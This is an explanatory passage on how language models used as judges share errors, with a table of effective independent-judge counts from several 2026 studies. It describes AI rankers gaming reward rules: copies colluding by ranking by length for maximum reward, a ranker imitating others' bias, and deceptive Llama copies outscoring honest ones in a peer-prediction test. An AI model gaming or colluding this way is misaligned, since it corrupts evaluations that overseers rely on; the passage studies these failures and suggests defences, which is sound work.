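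Language models used as rankers often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested models that chose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured shared errors in other labelling tasks. All three papers estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is equivalent to, using the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors.

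| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Shared errors violate the assumption of independence, but they don't always reward lying. If a model honestly reports a mistaken judgment, a copy that makes the same mistake will agree with it. But a different ranker that knows about the copies' bias can score higher by imitating it.

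Copies of one model may also deviate together, since they are likely to respond to a reward rule in the same way. If they all ranked answers by length, they would agree on every pair and earn the maximum reward, even with random labels. Nobody has reported testing this with the Kendall mechanism. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested a different peer-prediction rule on four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. Their rule rewards an answer for helping another model, the "expert", predict the other participants' answers. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive copies scored worse than honest ones when only one of the four was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest copies still scored better when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

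An organiser can reduce these problems by allowing only one copy of each model and choosing models that make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones raised it from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The organiser can hide brand names when rankers compare answers, but not when they judge which lab is most capable overall.
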